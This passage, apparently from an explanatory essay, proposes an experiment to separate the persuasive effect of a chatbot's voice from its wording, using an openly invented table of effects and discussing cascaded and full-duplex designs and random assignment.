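OpenAI also asked people to compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. A more pleasant voice may be harder to give up, but such short conversations can't show whether anyone becomes dependent on it. OpenAI says it is starting to measure emotional reliance over longer periods and introducing monitoring after launch.

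### An experiment that separates sound from wording

The four-week trial couldn't separate the effect of how its two voices sounded from the effect of what they said. Comparisons between a chatbot's voice and text versions usually have the same problem, because the wording differs too. Spoken replies are often shorter and more casual.

Damann, Knox and Lucas propose a formal way to study the effects of speech by treating its words, sound and visual elements as separate components. Researchers studying chatbots could apply this by varying the wording and the sound independently. They could prepare two versions of the same argument, one written for reading and one for speaking, and present each as text, in a neutral voice and in an expressive voice. They would randomly assign people to one of the six combinations or to a control group. The table gives invented effects on opinion, in points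 on a 100-point scale.

| Wording | Text | Neutral voice | Expressive voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for reading | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Written for speaking | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Presenting the spoken wording as text raises the effect from 4 to 6, and the expressive voice then raises it to 9, so sound accounts for only three of the five points between the text product and the voice product. In an ordinary comparison of the two products, researchers would have only the 4 and the 9, and would conclude that voice adds five points.

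However, the expressive voice adds only one point when the wording was written for reading. Its effect depends on the words, so researchers can't give a single figure for how much of the five points comes from sound. They should report the effect of the voice for each wording.

Recorded messages make this design easy, because everyone in a row receives the same words. Live conversations are harder, because people may answer a warm voice differently and so change what the chatbot says next. A cascaded system would help, because the same language model could write every reply without information about whether the participant will read or hear it. Any difference in the wording of the replies could then only come from how people responded or from chance.

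A cascaded system wouldn't reproduce the murmurs and quick reactions of full-duplex speech. To study those, researchers could give two groups the same full-duplex model but, for one group, instruct it to stay silent while the user is talking. They would need to check that the instruction didn't also change the model's wording.

Saying an opinion aloud may strengthen it, so participants' own speech could also affect the result. Researchers could therefore vary whether participants type or speak separately from whether they read or hear the replies. Everyone should enter their final opinions on the same screen, since people may round numbers more when they answer aloud.

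Random assignment matters when comparing voice with text. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI system, and 92% of the students used both voice and text at some point. Comparing each student's spoken debates with their own typed ones removes lasting differences between students, such as how talkative they are. But the students chose the channel each time, and someone might speak when relaxed at home and type when tired on a train. Assigning the channel at random for every debate would keep such circumstances from biasing the comparison.

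The six-way experiment would be large but feasible, needing about 9,600 people plus a control group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two combinations. If sound made no important difference with either wording, and the result held for other topics and voices, transcripts would be good enough for measuring persuasion. If an expressive voice added three points to the persuasive effect of the same words, a metric based only on transcripts would give both versions the same score.
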